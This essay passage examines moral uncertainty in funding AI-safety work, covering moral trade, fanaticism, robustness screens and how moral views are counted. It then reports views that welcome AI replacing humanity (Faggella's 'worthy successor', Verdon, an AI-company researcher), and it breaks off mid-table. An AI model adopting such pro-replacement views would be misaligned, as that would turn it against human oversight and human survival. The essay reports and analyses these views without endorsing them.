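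Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) wrote the suffering-focused half of the exchange in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*. They feared that readers convinced that the future would be bad might try to cause extinction or obstruct people preventing it. They asked writers to discuss practical ways of reducing suffering instead of how bad the future could be, to cite the best opposing arguments, and to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. In return, they expected joint research retreats with leading alignment researchers and better access to large donors.

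In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked writers on these topics to acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives, to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject and, where it seemed useful, to discuss approaches to alignment designed to reduce harm. Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Ord endorsed the document. Both sets of guidelines told writers to put honesty before cooperation if the two conflicted.

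The Effective Altruism Foundation reported several gains. Open Philanthropy granted it $1 million over two years, a large sum for an organisation with a planned 2020 budget of $994,000, and the Foundation expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in its work. In May 2019, it brought 21 researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading groups to a workshop on preventing the worst outcomes from AI. Nobody can tell how much of this would have happened without the guidelines. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that many of their recommendations would be worth following even if the other side did nothing in return, so they already had reason to do some of what they offered.

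The terms also look uneven. People who hold the total view already have a reason to worry about astronomical suffering, so they give up little by acknowledging it, while suffering-focused writers had to soften the case for their own values. A supporter who mainly wants more practical work on the worst outcomes could reasonably accept this, but one who thinks spreading suffering-focused values matters most could reasonably see it as a loss.

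The secrecy caused more trouble. Knutsson (2019), a philosopher who writes about suffering, complained to Open Philanthropy that the conduct was highly problematic, especially because it seemed to have happened behind the scenes. In a longer essay, he described a wider pattern of one-sided and opaque behaviour that he thinks has a corrupting influence on research. The Foundation admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner, and planned to reassess the benefits and drawbacks at the end of 2020. The agreement concerned what other people would say in public, and many of them had no part in negotiating it.

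Some suffering-focused writers think cooperation has benefits beyond any single deal. Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, argues that cooperating makes other people more willing to help and reduces some of the main risk factors for astronomical suffering.

### Trade after advanced AI

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what moral trade could achieve once AI systems are far more capable than people. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and they don't expect everyone to agree on which futures those are. They therefore think the most likely way to reach one is for some people to aim at it and trade with everyone else.

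In one example, most people in a society want a good future by ordinary standards, and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other reachable galaxies, both groups could get almost everything they wanted. Groups could also share the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create a society whose members have both. Advanced AI could remove some of the current obstacles to such deals by making unbreakable contracts and by searching for agreements with very little effort.

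MacAskill and Moorhouse are less hopeful about views on which value rises in proportion to resources, without limit and regardless of where the resources are. The total view is usually of this kind. Two groups with such views would each want every galaxy put to one specific use, so a compromise would probably give neither much more than it would get by keeping its own share. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. For example, two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that cares mainly about the environment.

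Projects like E may therefore be more common now than they will be later. Forethought notes that people with different views agree on basic improvements such as better health while their powers are limited, but that their aims diverge as technology lets them pursue exactly what they value. Preventing an AI catastrophe that both views consider bad is closer to a basic improvement than to a plan for using a galaxy.

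Threats could undo much of the benefit of trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can demand his resources by threatening to mistreat animals on a large scale. If bad things matter much more than good ones, carrying out threats with even a small fraction of future resources could destroy most of the future's value. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that prevented threats, or that it would last. They say they haven't studied the problem in depth, and that researchers avoid publishing on it because learning about threats can make them more likely.

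They still recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if it requires some sacrifice. The Effective Altruism Foundation had reached a similar conclusion from its own values, and its research agenda treated threats by powerful AI systems as possibly one of the largest sources of future suffering. Work on preventing threats could plausibly be project E, since threats that are carried out would also destroy value on the total view.

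### Those who cannot trade

A moral trade only has to be an improvement by the standards of the people who make it. Ord accepts that a trade could make things worse by everyone else's standards, but thinks such harms are unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part, since many trades will also please outsiders. However, people can take part only if they have something to offer.

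In the illustrative table, an equal split between A and B scores 60 on the present-people view and 20 on the pro-successor view. If E scores less than that, the donors' deal makes things worse on those views, and their supporters can do nothing about it without money or influence to bargain with. A screen would block E if it scored negatively on any listed view, however poor that view's supporters were. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if only a few people hold power after advanced AI arrives, the right moral views may have nobody to bargain for them.

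Some of those affected could not bargain, however much power others were willing to share. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot protest or organise, which is how groups that suffered discrimination won many of their rights. Future people cannot object to a deal that prevents them from existing. Designers could build AI systems that never complain, even about work that is bad for them.

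People who care about digital minds can trade on their behalf. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a minority who care could improve digital minds' welfare considerably, even if most people are indifferent, provided that the improvements are cheap. A donor who cares about D (protections for AI systems) could start now by offering to fund E in exchange for other donors' support for D. What she gets will depend on her budget and how much the other donors want her help, not on how badly the AI systems are suffering.

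## Robustness as protection against fanatical moral views

Bargaining and trade give a moral view influence according to the credence or the money behind it. Expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted average, also considers how much is at stake on each view. A view that a donor almost entirely rejects can then decide her choice if its stakes are large enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and a robustness screen appeals to some people because it seems to prevent this problem.

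### How averaging produces fanaticism

Suppose a donor has a total credence of 99.9% in several ordinary moral views, each of which scores its best option at 100. She has a credence of 0.1% in one further view, which scores A (preventing extinction) at 1,000,000 on the same scale. These numbers, like those in the illustrative table, are invented. The further view adds 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 points to A's average. The ordinary views together can add at most 0.999 × 100 = 99.9 points to any rival, so A wins, and it would still win if every ordinary view scored it at −100.

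Larger stakes can make up for a smaller credence, so lowering the credence doesn't remove the problem. If A is worth nothing on the other views, a view with credence *p* determines the choice once its stakes exceed 100 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* points. That is 99,900 points at a credence of 0.1%, and about 100 million at one in a million. The illustrative table doesn't show this effect because it sets every view's best option at 100.

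Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every person. If an insect's suffering would matter as much as a person's, even a one-in-a-million credence that insects suffer makes them the larger concern on average. Heiyau therefore spends nearly all her time and money on a project she thinks is almost certainly worthless.

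### Why the problem arises with AI

Few decisions have stakes as large as those people attribute to AI, since on the total view preventing extinction protects every happy life that might ever exist. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines a donor choosing between work on AI risk and work on poverty, where the total view rates AI risk hundreds of times more cost-effective. If she averaged the moral views, weighting each by her credence in it, she would give her whole budget to AI risk even with only a 1% credence in the total view.

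Digital minds raise the stakes further, since computers might run far more minds than any planet could support. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, this research might let simulated people live blissful lives for ever. Maximising expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

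Fanaticism can also count against AI work. Suppose the donor with a 0.1% credence in the million-point view has another 0.1% credence in a suffering-focused view on which A is worth −2,000,000. Together the two views lower A's average by 1,000 points, far more than the remaining 99.8% of her credence could restore. Her decision now depends on which of the two views has the larger stakes, though she barely believes either and has no good way to measure those stakes.

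### A shield against compulsion

Because a screen uses only the sign of each score, a score of 1,000,000 counts for no more than a score of 1, however large A's supporters say the future will be. So a donor never has to fund a project because of one view alone.

This protection is incomplete, because a screen often leaves the donor several options to choose from. If she then chooses by averaging, the extreme view regains much of its influence. For example, if she adds the million-point view to the illustrative table and picks the passing portfolio with the highest average, A gets almost five sixths of the money, the most the screen allows.

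The screen prevents a view with very low credence from compelling the donor to act, but it also lets such a view stop her from acting. Suppose she has a 0.1% credence in a view on which every AI intervention is wrong, because even safety work makes a technology that should not exist more respectable. A, B, C and D all score −1 on this view, as does any mixture of them. The screen therefore rejects every option, and the donor keeps her money.

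A view can block an option under a screen with any negative score, but it can dominate an average only if its stakes grow as its credence shrinks. The loss can also be greater with a screen. Keeping the money loses 100% of the achievable value on all four views in the illustrative table, while giving everything to A loses 120% on the suffering-focused view, 110% on the pro-successor view, and nothing on the other two.

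A strict screen that admits only projects with positive value under every view a person finds at all plausible will reject everything if she has even a slight credence in nihilism, the theory that nothing is good or bad, because every project has zero value under nihilism. She can solve this by admitting any project that isn't harmful under any of the views, but that change doesn't help if one of them condemns everything.

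Supporters of screening can reasonably reply that it was only meant to consider plausible views, but they then need a way to test plausibility.

### A minimum credence

The simplest test is a minimum credence. If a view needs at least 1% to count, neither of the 0.1% views affects the donor's choice.

Nobody has a good argument for a threshold of 1% rather than 0.5% or 5%. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) defines the problem precisely but leaves this number open. It calls a method *k*-fanatical if, whatever views and options a person starts with, some further views with a total credence of at most *k* would settle the choice if added. A method that is *k*-fanatical for every *k*, however small, is Pascalian, after Pascal's argument for betting on God. Averaging with unlimited stakes is Pascalian, as the arithmetic above shows. A 1% threshold prevents that, but a view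 with a credence of exactly 1% still adds 10,000 points to A.

The threshold also creates a sudden jump. At a credence of 0.99% the million-point view has no influence, and at 1.01% it determines how the whole budget is spent. A donor whose credence drifts back and forth across 1% from month to month would keep reversing her grants. Someone could also push a view below the threshold by dividing it into two versions, each with half the credence.

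One defence of thresholds is that people can't be expected to distinguish very small probabilities from zero. Wilkinson objects that if we may ignore anything below 1% because we can't be precise, we may ignore anything below 2% for the same reason, and so on until we may ignore everything. He also doubts the instincts behind thresholds. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

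### Caps on stakes

A donor could instead cap the points any view can assign. With a cap of 10,000, the 0.1% view adds only 10 points to A and loses to ordinary views that agree on a rival. A view can dominate only if its credence multiplied by 10,000 exceeds what the others contribute, which takes a credence of about 1%. The cap therefore acts like a threshold at that credence, except that a view's influence rises gradually instead of jumping. Splitting a view into identical halves makes no difference, because the halves add up to the same contribution.

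A cap misrepresents the views it limits. On the total view, saving ten million lives is a thousand times better than saving ten thousand. If each life counts as one point, a cap of ten thousand points or lower gives both the same score.

Caps also make choices depend on scale. Suppose a donor who caps value at 10,000 lives can save 100 lives for certain or take a 90% chance of saving 200. The gamble saves 180 lives on average, so she takes it. If both options are 100 times larger, the certain option saves 10,000 lives and the gamble offers a 90% chance of saving 20,000. The cap counts those 20,000 lives as 10,000, so the gamble is worth only 9,000. She now chooses the certain option, although only the scale has changed. Wilkinson thinks this is indefensible when the units are lives, since a life doesn't become less valuable because somebody has saved many others.

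If the cap applies to all the value that ever exists, a world whose earlier inhabitants were very happy is already closer to it, so a donor might have to study ancient Egypt before choosing between two AI grants. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology objection. The donor could avoid it by capping only the difference that her own grant makes, but she would still be indifferent between a very large benefit and one a thousand times larger.

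### Scaling each view's scores

A third remedy is to set every view's best option at 100, as the illustrative table does. A view with a credence of 0.1% can then add at most 0.1 points to any option's score.

Rescaling can hide differences in stakes that ought to matter. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a person has a 60% credence that eating meat is fine and a 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. If it is fine, she only slightly prefers meat. Most people would say she should skip the meat. But if the gap between her two options is rescaled to 100 on each view, eating meat averages 60 and refraining averages 40, so the average favors eating meat.

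She could give each view an equal range across many decisions instead of within each one. Suppose she expects to make a hundred decisions. On an ordinary view they matter equally, so each gets 1 of that view's 100 points. On the total view, nearly everything depends on a single decision about AI, which gets all 100. The total view now settles the AI decision at any credence above about 1% and has no influence on the other ninety-nine. The 1% threshold depends on how many decisions she counts, so this exchange may be less fair than it seems. If she counts a thousand, a credence of about 0.1% is enough.

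### Bargaining

Plant recommends internal bargaining, an early sketch of the marketplace theory he later developed with Kaczmarek and Lloyd. The representative of a view with a credence of 0.1% would control $1,000 of a million-dollar budget, however high the stakes are according to that view. In Plant's example, a donor is about to pay for malaria nets when she hears about the Against Hell Foundation, which reliably converts people to a religion and, if the religion is true, saves them from eternal damnation. She has almost no credence in the religion, but under averaging she should pay for conversions. Under bargaining, the religion's representative gets a trivial sum.

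This limits the influence of extreme views without ignoring them, and it needs no threshold. One drawback is that the representatives have no reason to learn more about ethics. If studying ethics would probably raise a view's credence from 40% to 50%, the other view's representative would oppose spending time on it, and Plant admits that the value of moral inquiry is hard to explain on this model.

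The Nash rule, which picks the deal with the largest credence-weighted product of gains over the disagreement score, protects less reliably. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when it gives everything to a minority view's favourite option. Call the views the majority and the minority. The condition is

minority credence ÷ majority credence > (*L*₁ ÷ *G*₁) × (*G*₂ ÷ *L*₂)

where *L* is the difference between the two favourite options on each view, and *G* is how much better the minority's favourite is than a failure to agree. The subscript 1 refers to the majority view and 2 to the minority view.

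Suppose the minority view has a credence of 1%. On each view, its own favourite scores 100 and the other's scores 0. Failure scores −20,000 on the majority view and −10 on the minority view. The right-hand side is then (100 ÷ 20,000) × (110 ÷ 100) = 0.0055. The left-hand side is 1 ÷ 99, or about 0.01, which is larger, so the minority gets the whole budget. Failure would be so bad for the majority that its delegates accept any deal, while the minority's delegates have little to lose.

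The minority can also gain influence when it prefers no deal to the majority's favourite option. If the money goes unspent without a deal, and a donor has 99.9% credence in the total view and 0.1% in the suffering-focused view, the Nash rule gives A about 83% of the money in the illustrative table and B the rest. Separate budgets would give A 99.9%. B gets more under the Nash rule because the suffering-focused delegates can veto a deal. If a view condemned every AI intervention, no deal would be acceptable to all the delegates, and that view would block every intervention, as it does under the screen.

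Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the Nash rule is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than averaging, though not immune. They add that nobody can tell whether their condition holds in realistic cases until someone settles what counts as failure. They also doubt that fanaticism is clearly a fault.

### Whether fanaticism is a mistake

Wilkinson defends fanaticism, at least where the uncertainty is about facts. One of his arguments, which comes from Nick Beckstead, starts with a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion. The gamble seems better, and another gamble with a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still. If each step is an improvement, and if betterness carries over from one step to the next, then after about 21 million steps you prefer a chance below one in a billion to saving a life for certain.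 To avoid this result, you have to say that at some point no increase in the number of lives, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability.

Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects faces this difficulty. A theory must either be reckless, trading any sure benefit for a tiny chance of something enormous; be timid, passing up gains of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk; or allow X to be better than Y and Y better than Z without X being better than Z.

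The philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a position between these. According to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he thinks sceptics should accept that taking the long shot is rationally permissible but not required. A donor could then decline it without having to defend a threshold.

These arguments don't transfer directly to moral uncertainty. Wilkinson's donor knows that saving lives is good and doubts only that her gamble will succeed. Plant compares a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives with converting one person, for certain, to a religion. You think the religion has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and if it is true, the conversion is worth a billion lives. He thinks it is no mistake to choose the first option over saving one life for certain, but that it is a mistake to choose the second. Saving the billion lives would certainly be valuable if it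 happened, whereas you think the conversion itself almost certainly has no value. Someone who denies that stakes on different moral views share a common unit can also reject the step-by-step argument as applied to moral views, since no number of points on one view would make up for a lost fraction of credence in another.

Defenders of averaging reply that moral and factual doubt call for the same treatment, so anyone who acts on small chances of enormous stakes when the doubt is factual should also do so when it is moral. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, claims that a person who is unsure about fanaticism ends up a fanatic anyway. If a donor is 99% confident that moral stakes are capped and averages over the remaining 1%, the uncapped stakes will decide her choice. She can avoid this only by also refusing to average over her doubts about the cap.

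McLaughlin's essay *Getting on a different train*, which draws on a 1996 article by the economist Tyler Cowen, offers the most general argument that every way of avoiding fanaticism has a drawback. The argument starts with two options, the first better than the second in every respect except total well-being, and keeps adding well-being to the second. Either the second eventually becomes better, in which case well-being can outweigh everything else, or each addition counts for less and less until further well-being hardly matters. Cowen's result applies to every theory that gives some weight to well-being and can compare any two options. McLaughlin argues that a method for combining moral views has the same problem if it can compare any two options.

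Commenters objected that this is too strong, since scaling each view's scores to the available options prevents fanaticism while still ranking every option. McLaughlin replied that this method can't be extended to unlimited sets of options. It works for limited sets, but adding an irrelevant option can reverse a ranking.

McLaughlin's own solution is to stop requiring that every pair of options be comparable, and to use judgment where values conflict. A robustness screen already drops that requirement, because it passes or fails options without ranking them. That is why it can resist enormous stakes. But McLaughlin would have people judge case by case how much a doubtful view should count, while a screen rejects an option for a single negative score.

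## How moral views are told apart and weighted

Averaging, bargaining and screening all start from a list of moral views, so someone has to decide what counts as a separate view. Philosophers call this individuation, and it can determine which project gets funded.

A donor could list suffering-focused ethics as one view or as three, because its supporters disagree about how much priority to give to preventing suffering. Some think that only suffering counts. Others think happiness has value but can never make up for extreme suffering, and still others would count a unit of suffering as, say, 100 times as important as a unit of happiness. These people would disagree about whether to accept one pinprick in return for a paradise, but they might agree about most grants.

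In the illustrative table, if the total, suffering-focused and present-people views have equal weight, A (preventing extinction) averages 60 and B (preventing large-scale cruelty and conflict) averages 50. Suppose the donor lists three versions of the suffering-focused view, all with the same invented scores, and gives all five views equal weight. A's average falls to (100 − 20 − 20 − 20 + 100) / 5 = 28, and B's rises to (30 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 20) / 5 = 70. B now ranks first, although nobody has learned anything new about AI or ethics. Supporters of the total view could split their view too, since they disagree about whether well-being consists of pleasure or of getting what one wants. Three versions of the total view and one of each of the others would put A ahead by 76 to 42.

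Lloyd describes a similar pattern among investors. People offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar people offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four fifths into stocks. They think they are spreading their risks, but their mix of stocks and bonds depends largely on which funds the provider offers.

One remedy is to divide a view's credence among its versions instead of adding credence for each one. If the donor has a credence of one third in suffering-focused ethics as a whole, each of the three versions gets one ninth, and the averages are 60 and 50 again. This works for any number of versions, but only if she starts with a credence in the whole group. She might have good reason to raise the total if, for instance, a newly discovered version escapes an objection that had put her off the others, but not merely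 because the same conviction has more names.

### How each rule responds

The next table compares several rules for a donor whose credences, also invented, are 0.4 in the suffering-focused view, 0.35 in the total view and 0.25 in the present-people view. In the right-hand column, she splits the suffering-focused view into three identical versions, each with a third of its credence.

| Rule | One suffering-focused view | Three identical versions |
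|---|---|---|
| Average, with equal weight for each listed view | A | B |
| Average, weighted by credence | B | B |
| Majority, with one vote for each listed view | A | B |
| Follow the view with the highest credence | B | A |
| Choose the option most likely to be best | A | A |
| Robustness screen | B and C pass | B and C pass |

Dividing a view into several versions helps it in a vote that counts each listed view once, but hurts it if the donor follows only the view she finds most likely. A suffering-focused donor would therefore want to list many versions of her view under the first rule and few under the second. Dividing a view into identical versions doesn't affect bargaining methods. In the Nash product, the versions' exponents add up to the original credence. If each view has an imaginary owner, the owners of identical versions would spend their shares on the same project.

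Exact copies of a view don't affect a screen, because a copy adds no new objection. Credence doesn't affect it either, beyond any minimum a view needs to get on the list. But versions of a view can differ, and each one that disagrees adds a possible veto. Suppose C (incident reporting) scores −2 on one version of suffering-focused ethics, because safer products would speed up the spread of AI, and B scores −5 on another, because a peaceful world would settle space sooner. Both options then fail, and no single option passes. A portfolio can still pass if D (protections for AI systems) keeps its score of 60 on the second version, since putting nine tenths of the money on B and one tenth on D would score 1.5 there.

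Splitting a group of moral views into separate versions can never help an option pass, as long as the group's score is an average of the versions' scores. For example, A's score of −20 might be the average of 40, −30 and −70. An average can be negative only if at least one score is negative, so an option that failed before the split also fails after it.

Merging views has the opposite effect. If the donor combines the total and suffering-focused views into one broad view that counts everyone who will ever live, and averages their scores, A gets 40 and passes. People can therefore try to block a project under a screen by looking for another version of a view, or try to save it by looking for a broader category.

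### The dispute over favourite theories

Many people deal with moral uncertainty by identifying with one theory, such as Kantianism, libertarianism or utilitarianism, and doing what it recommends. In 2014 the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended this rule, known as My Favourite Theory, partly because it never requires anyone to compare stakes across theories.

The best-known objection to acting on one's favourite theory, the one in which one has the most credence, appears in MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). In the example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so her favourite theory permits it. She then learns that what she called utilitarianism covers two slightly different theories, and she gives each 30%. Her favourite theory is now the one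 that forbids the killing, although her opinion of the killing itself has not changed.

Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as versions of the same theory only if you are certain you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different acts. This removes the arbitrariness, but it divides moral views very finely. The three versions of suffering-focused ethics would be separate theories, because a donor can't be certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. The total view would also split into separate theories.

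One rule for acting under moral uncertainty is to follow the theory in which one has the most credence. *Moral Uncertainty* argues that counting each version of a moral view as a separate theory creates a worse problem for this rule than it solves, because a person's favourite theory may then have hardly any of her credence. In its example, Tracy is choosing between a larger total benefit, shared unequally, and a slightly smaller one, shared equally. She is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but she doesn't know exactly how much more, so she has 1% credence in each of 98 versions. The remaining 2% is in utilitarianism. All 98 versions favour the equal distribution, but utilitarianism is her favourite theory, so under the rule she should choose the unequal one.

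Gustafsson (2022) replied in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the example relies on one of two ideas. One is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, a rule that can lead people to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The other is that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a better way to tell theories apart, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. The reply is clever, but it doesn't identify that better way. One candidate is to group theories that can measure value in the same units. That might group the total view with a version of suffering-focused ethics that counts suffering 100 times as heavily, even though the two disagree about A.

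Gustafsson also suggests that a rule may be right to be biased against theories with an arbitrary element, since arbitrariness is a flaw in a theory. For a suffering-focused donor, this would favour the most extreme version, that only suffering counts, because it doesn't require a reason for giving suffering a weight of 100 rather than 101.

Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory in the same paper, for a different reason. Suppose a donor is split equally between two views and knows that a forthcoming article will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, though not which one. After reading it, she will choose between an option that scores 5 on the view the article supports and 1 on the other, and a compromise that scores 4 on both. If she follows her favourite theory, she will reject the compromise. Whichever view is true, there is a 60% chance that the article supports it, so her expected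 score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for the compromise. Gustafsson shows that the same problem affects several other rules that avoid comparing stakes across theories, including some that rescale each view's scores.

One of those rules, choosing the option most likely to be best, gives Tracy the sensible answer however she divides the theories. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rule's answer depends on how she divides the options. The donor in the table above has a total credence of 0.6 in views that favour A. If she splits A into alignment research and safety regulation, and the total view favours research while the present-people view favours regulation, neither gets more than 0.35, so B wins with 0.4.

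### Requiring a verdict to hold under every division

The problem also affects metanormative bracketing, a newer rule that sets aside moral views that cannot compare the available options. Di Giovanni (2025), in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, gives the example of Elena, an engineer who finds a dangerous design flaw and can either leak it to the press or report it internally. If she sorts her beliefs into consequentialism and virtue ethics, the rule permits either choice. If she divides each of these in two, for instance by splitting virtue ethics into a version that puts honesty first and one that puts loyalty first, the rule permits only the leak.

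An entrant in the essay competition for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026 proposed a stricter standard. A verdict would count only if it held under every legitimate way of dividing the views. A division is legitimate if the views it groups together share real content, such as a moral theory or principles about evidence, and if the person fixes the criterion before looking at the choice. These conditions stop people from grouping views together just because the views support the answer they want. The proposal is tentative and has had little scrutiny. The judges, who included Di Giovanni, received 76 entries and awarded the first and second prizes to other essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*).

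The effect of this standard depends on the rule it is combined with. It changes nothing under a credence-weighted average if the versions of a view are identical, because splitting the credence among them leaves every average the same. Under an average that gives every listed view equal weight, it rules out almost every comparison between options. Suppose a donor consults the first three views in the illustrative table and may list any number of copies of each. Of the six comparisons between A, B, C and D, only B's advantage over D holds however many copies are listed, because B scores higher than D on all three views. Even B's large lead over C disappears if the donor lists 24 copies of the present-people view. With a screen, the standard amounts to using the finest legitimate division, since an option that passes under that division also passes under every coarser one.

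The entrant accepts that the standard would leave more choices undecided and considers this a reasonable trade-off. The entrant also admits that the proposal's weakest point is that somebody still has to decide which ways of dividing up moral views are legitimate. Grouping all suffering-focused views together seems legitimate because they share a priority. Grouping the total and suffering-focused views also seems legitimate because both count everyone who will ever live, but that grouping let A pass the screen.

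### Where credences come from

Dividing credence protects an average only if the donor has credences to divide. If she doesn't, she might treat every possibility as equally likely, but the result would then depend on which question she asks first. If she first asks whether future people count, she gives half her credence to the present-people view and a quarter each to the total and suffering-focused views, so A averages 70 and B 42.5. If she first asks whether suffering has priority, she gives half to the suffering-focused view and a quarter to each of the others, so A averages 40 and B 62.5.

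If a credence measures how likely a view is to be true, philosophical argument is its most natural source. Arguments can show that a view contradicts itself or has implications its supporters can't accept, but they rarely show that it deserves a credence of 40% instead of 35%. That difference can change the ranking. In the illustrative table, B overtakes A once the credence in the suffering-focused view passes about 38%, if the total and present-people views share the rest equally. *Moral Uncertainty* assumes that people have well-defined credences in moral theories, and says that its method would need to change if they didn't.

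Philosophers write more about the views that interest them, so a neglected view may look weak only because few people have tried to defend it. Argument may also be unable to settle some differences between views. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of how anyone could get evidence favoring one of two theories that rank every option identically but differ on how much is at stake. A donor who held only the total view would act the same way if all its stakes were doubled, but the doubling would change the view's influence in an average across views.

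Every argument relies partly on intuition, because somebody has to find its premises plausible. Lloyd's intuition is that a person should split donations in proportion to her credences. He defends it by reporting that it survives reflection much better than intuitions in favour of proportional splitting under factual uncertainty, such as the investors' habit. Reflection is a sensible way for one person to test her own beliefs, but two people can reflect equally carefully and still have opposite intuitions about whether an empty universe would be a loss.

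A survey of philosophers would draw on more than one person's judgment, but their errors may not cancel out, because philosophers read the same books and teach one another. The results would also depend on which answers the survey offers. If the options were consequentialism, duty-based theories and character-based theories, a consequentialist who holds the total view and one who holds a suffering-focused view would choose the same answer. The survey would not measure the division of credence that matters most to the choice between A and B. A longer list of answers might well produce different totals, just as investors divide their money differently when they have more options. The choice of respondents matters too. A survey of theologians would presumably have put fewer utilitarians in Rethink Priorities' parliament than the survey of effective altruists did.

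Weighting moral views by how many people hold them gives experts no special standing. But most people have never compared the total view with the present-people view, so a pollster's wording would shape many of their answers. The number of people who hold a view also changes for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as its supporters having larger families. Future people and animals can't answer, even though moral views disagree about how much they matter.

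Weighting moral views by how many people hold them is easier to defend as fair than as a way to estimate which views are correct. A government spending taxpayers' money on AI safety might owe each citizen some influence, whether or not that citizen's values are correct. The resulting weights would measure each view's support, so a donor who used them as credences would be treating popularity as evidence of truth.

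A donor can make some progress without deciding which source to trust by working out the credence at which her decision would change and checking whether any source's estimate is past it. If every estimate for the suffering-focused view is well below 38%, she can fund A without settling on an exact figure, provided she accepts the table's scale. If she thinks the stakes on that view are one and a half times as large as the table assumes, the threshold drops to about 29%.

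## Whether pro-successor and AI-welfare views should count

After a donor has distinguished her moral views from one another, she still has to decide which ones to include in a robustness screen. This decision matters more than how much credence she gives each view, because any included view can rule out an intervention. Pro-successor views are the most contentious case. Many people who work on AI risk find them abhorrent and would never include them, but including them changes which interventions pass.

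Suppose a donor consults only the total view and the present-people view. In the illustrative table, A (preventing extinction) scores 100 on both, so it passes. If she adds the pro-successor view, A fails because it scores −10 on that view, however small her credence in it.

Averaging responds more gradually. Suppose she averages all four views, gives the pro-successor view a credence of *p*, and divides the rest equally among the other three. A averages 60 on those three, and B (preventing large-scale cruelty and conflict) averages 50. On the same invented scores, the overall averages are

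A: 60(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 60 − 70*p*

B: 50(1 − *p*) + 50*p* = 50

A ranks first until *p* reaches one seventh, or about 14%. B ranks first from there to about 35%, and D (protections for AI systems) ranks first above that.

These thresholds depend on which other views she includes and how she scales the scores. If she leaves out the suffering-focused view, A stays in the lead until her credence in the pro-successor view reaches about 46%, when D overtakes it. If she includes all four views but multiplies the pro-successor scores by ten, B overtakes A at a credence of only 1.6%.

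### Four positions that people run together

People use "successionism" for several different claims, and A does well on some of them.

The most modest of these views is that AI systems may have interests that matter morally. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, sees a real chance that future societies will seriously disenfranchise digital minds, and suggests giving them basic political rights. A person can accept that AI systems have interests without wanting them to replace humans.

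A stronger claim is that some AI successors would be as valuable as human descendants. Barnett's position, described earlier, is close to this. In a related argument, Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that creating beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. That is a reason to want artificial offspring, but they could live alongside human children.

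The third claim is that replacing humanity would be good if the successor were good enough. Sigal Samuel's Vox report *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised in New York in September 2025. Its subject was the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella argued that the capacity for experience may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is only its present carrier. If AI could spread it much further, and have experiences better than any we can imagine, he thinks we should consider letting it.

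The last claim is that replacement is good, or at least fine, whatever the successor is like. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the movement called effective accelerationism, comes close to this view. According to Vox, he has faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems and wants people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel over drinks that he was content for humans not to survive, because AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. Few people may hold this position without qualification. Someone who says any successor will do may be assuming that it will be conscious.

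Some people add that replacement is inevitable. That is a forecast, and a person can believe it and be horrified.

Some arguments for letting AI systems make major decisions do not require humanity to die out. Bentham's Bulldog wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, but only after those systems have proved trustworthy, and he suggests that humans could keep control of the nearby part of space. According to Wisdom of Crowds' *Humanity Matters*, Tom Davidson of Forethought has argued that if AI is going to concentrate power, rule by AI might be better than rule by a few people.

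The positions differ most about how a replacement happens.

| Position | An AI system kills everyone | People gradually choose AI successors |
|---|---|---|
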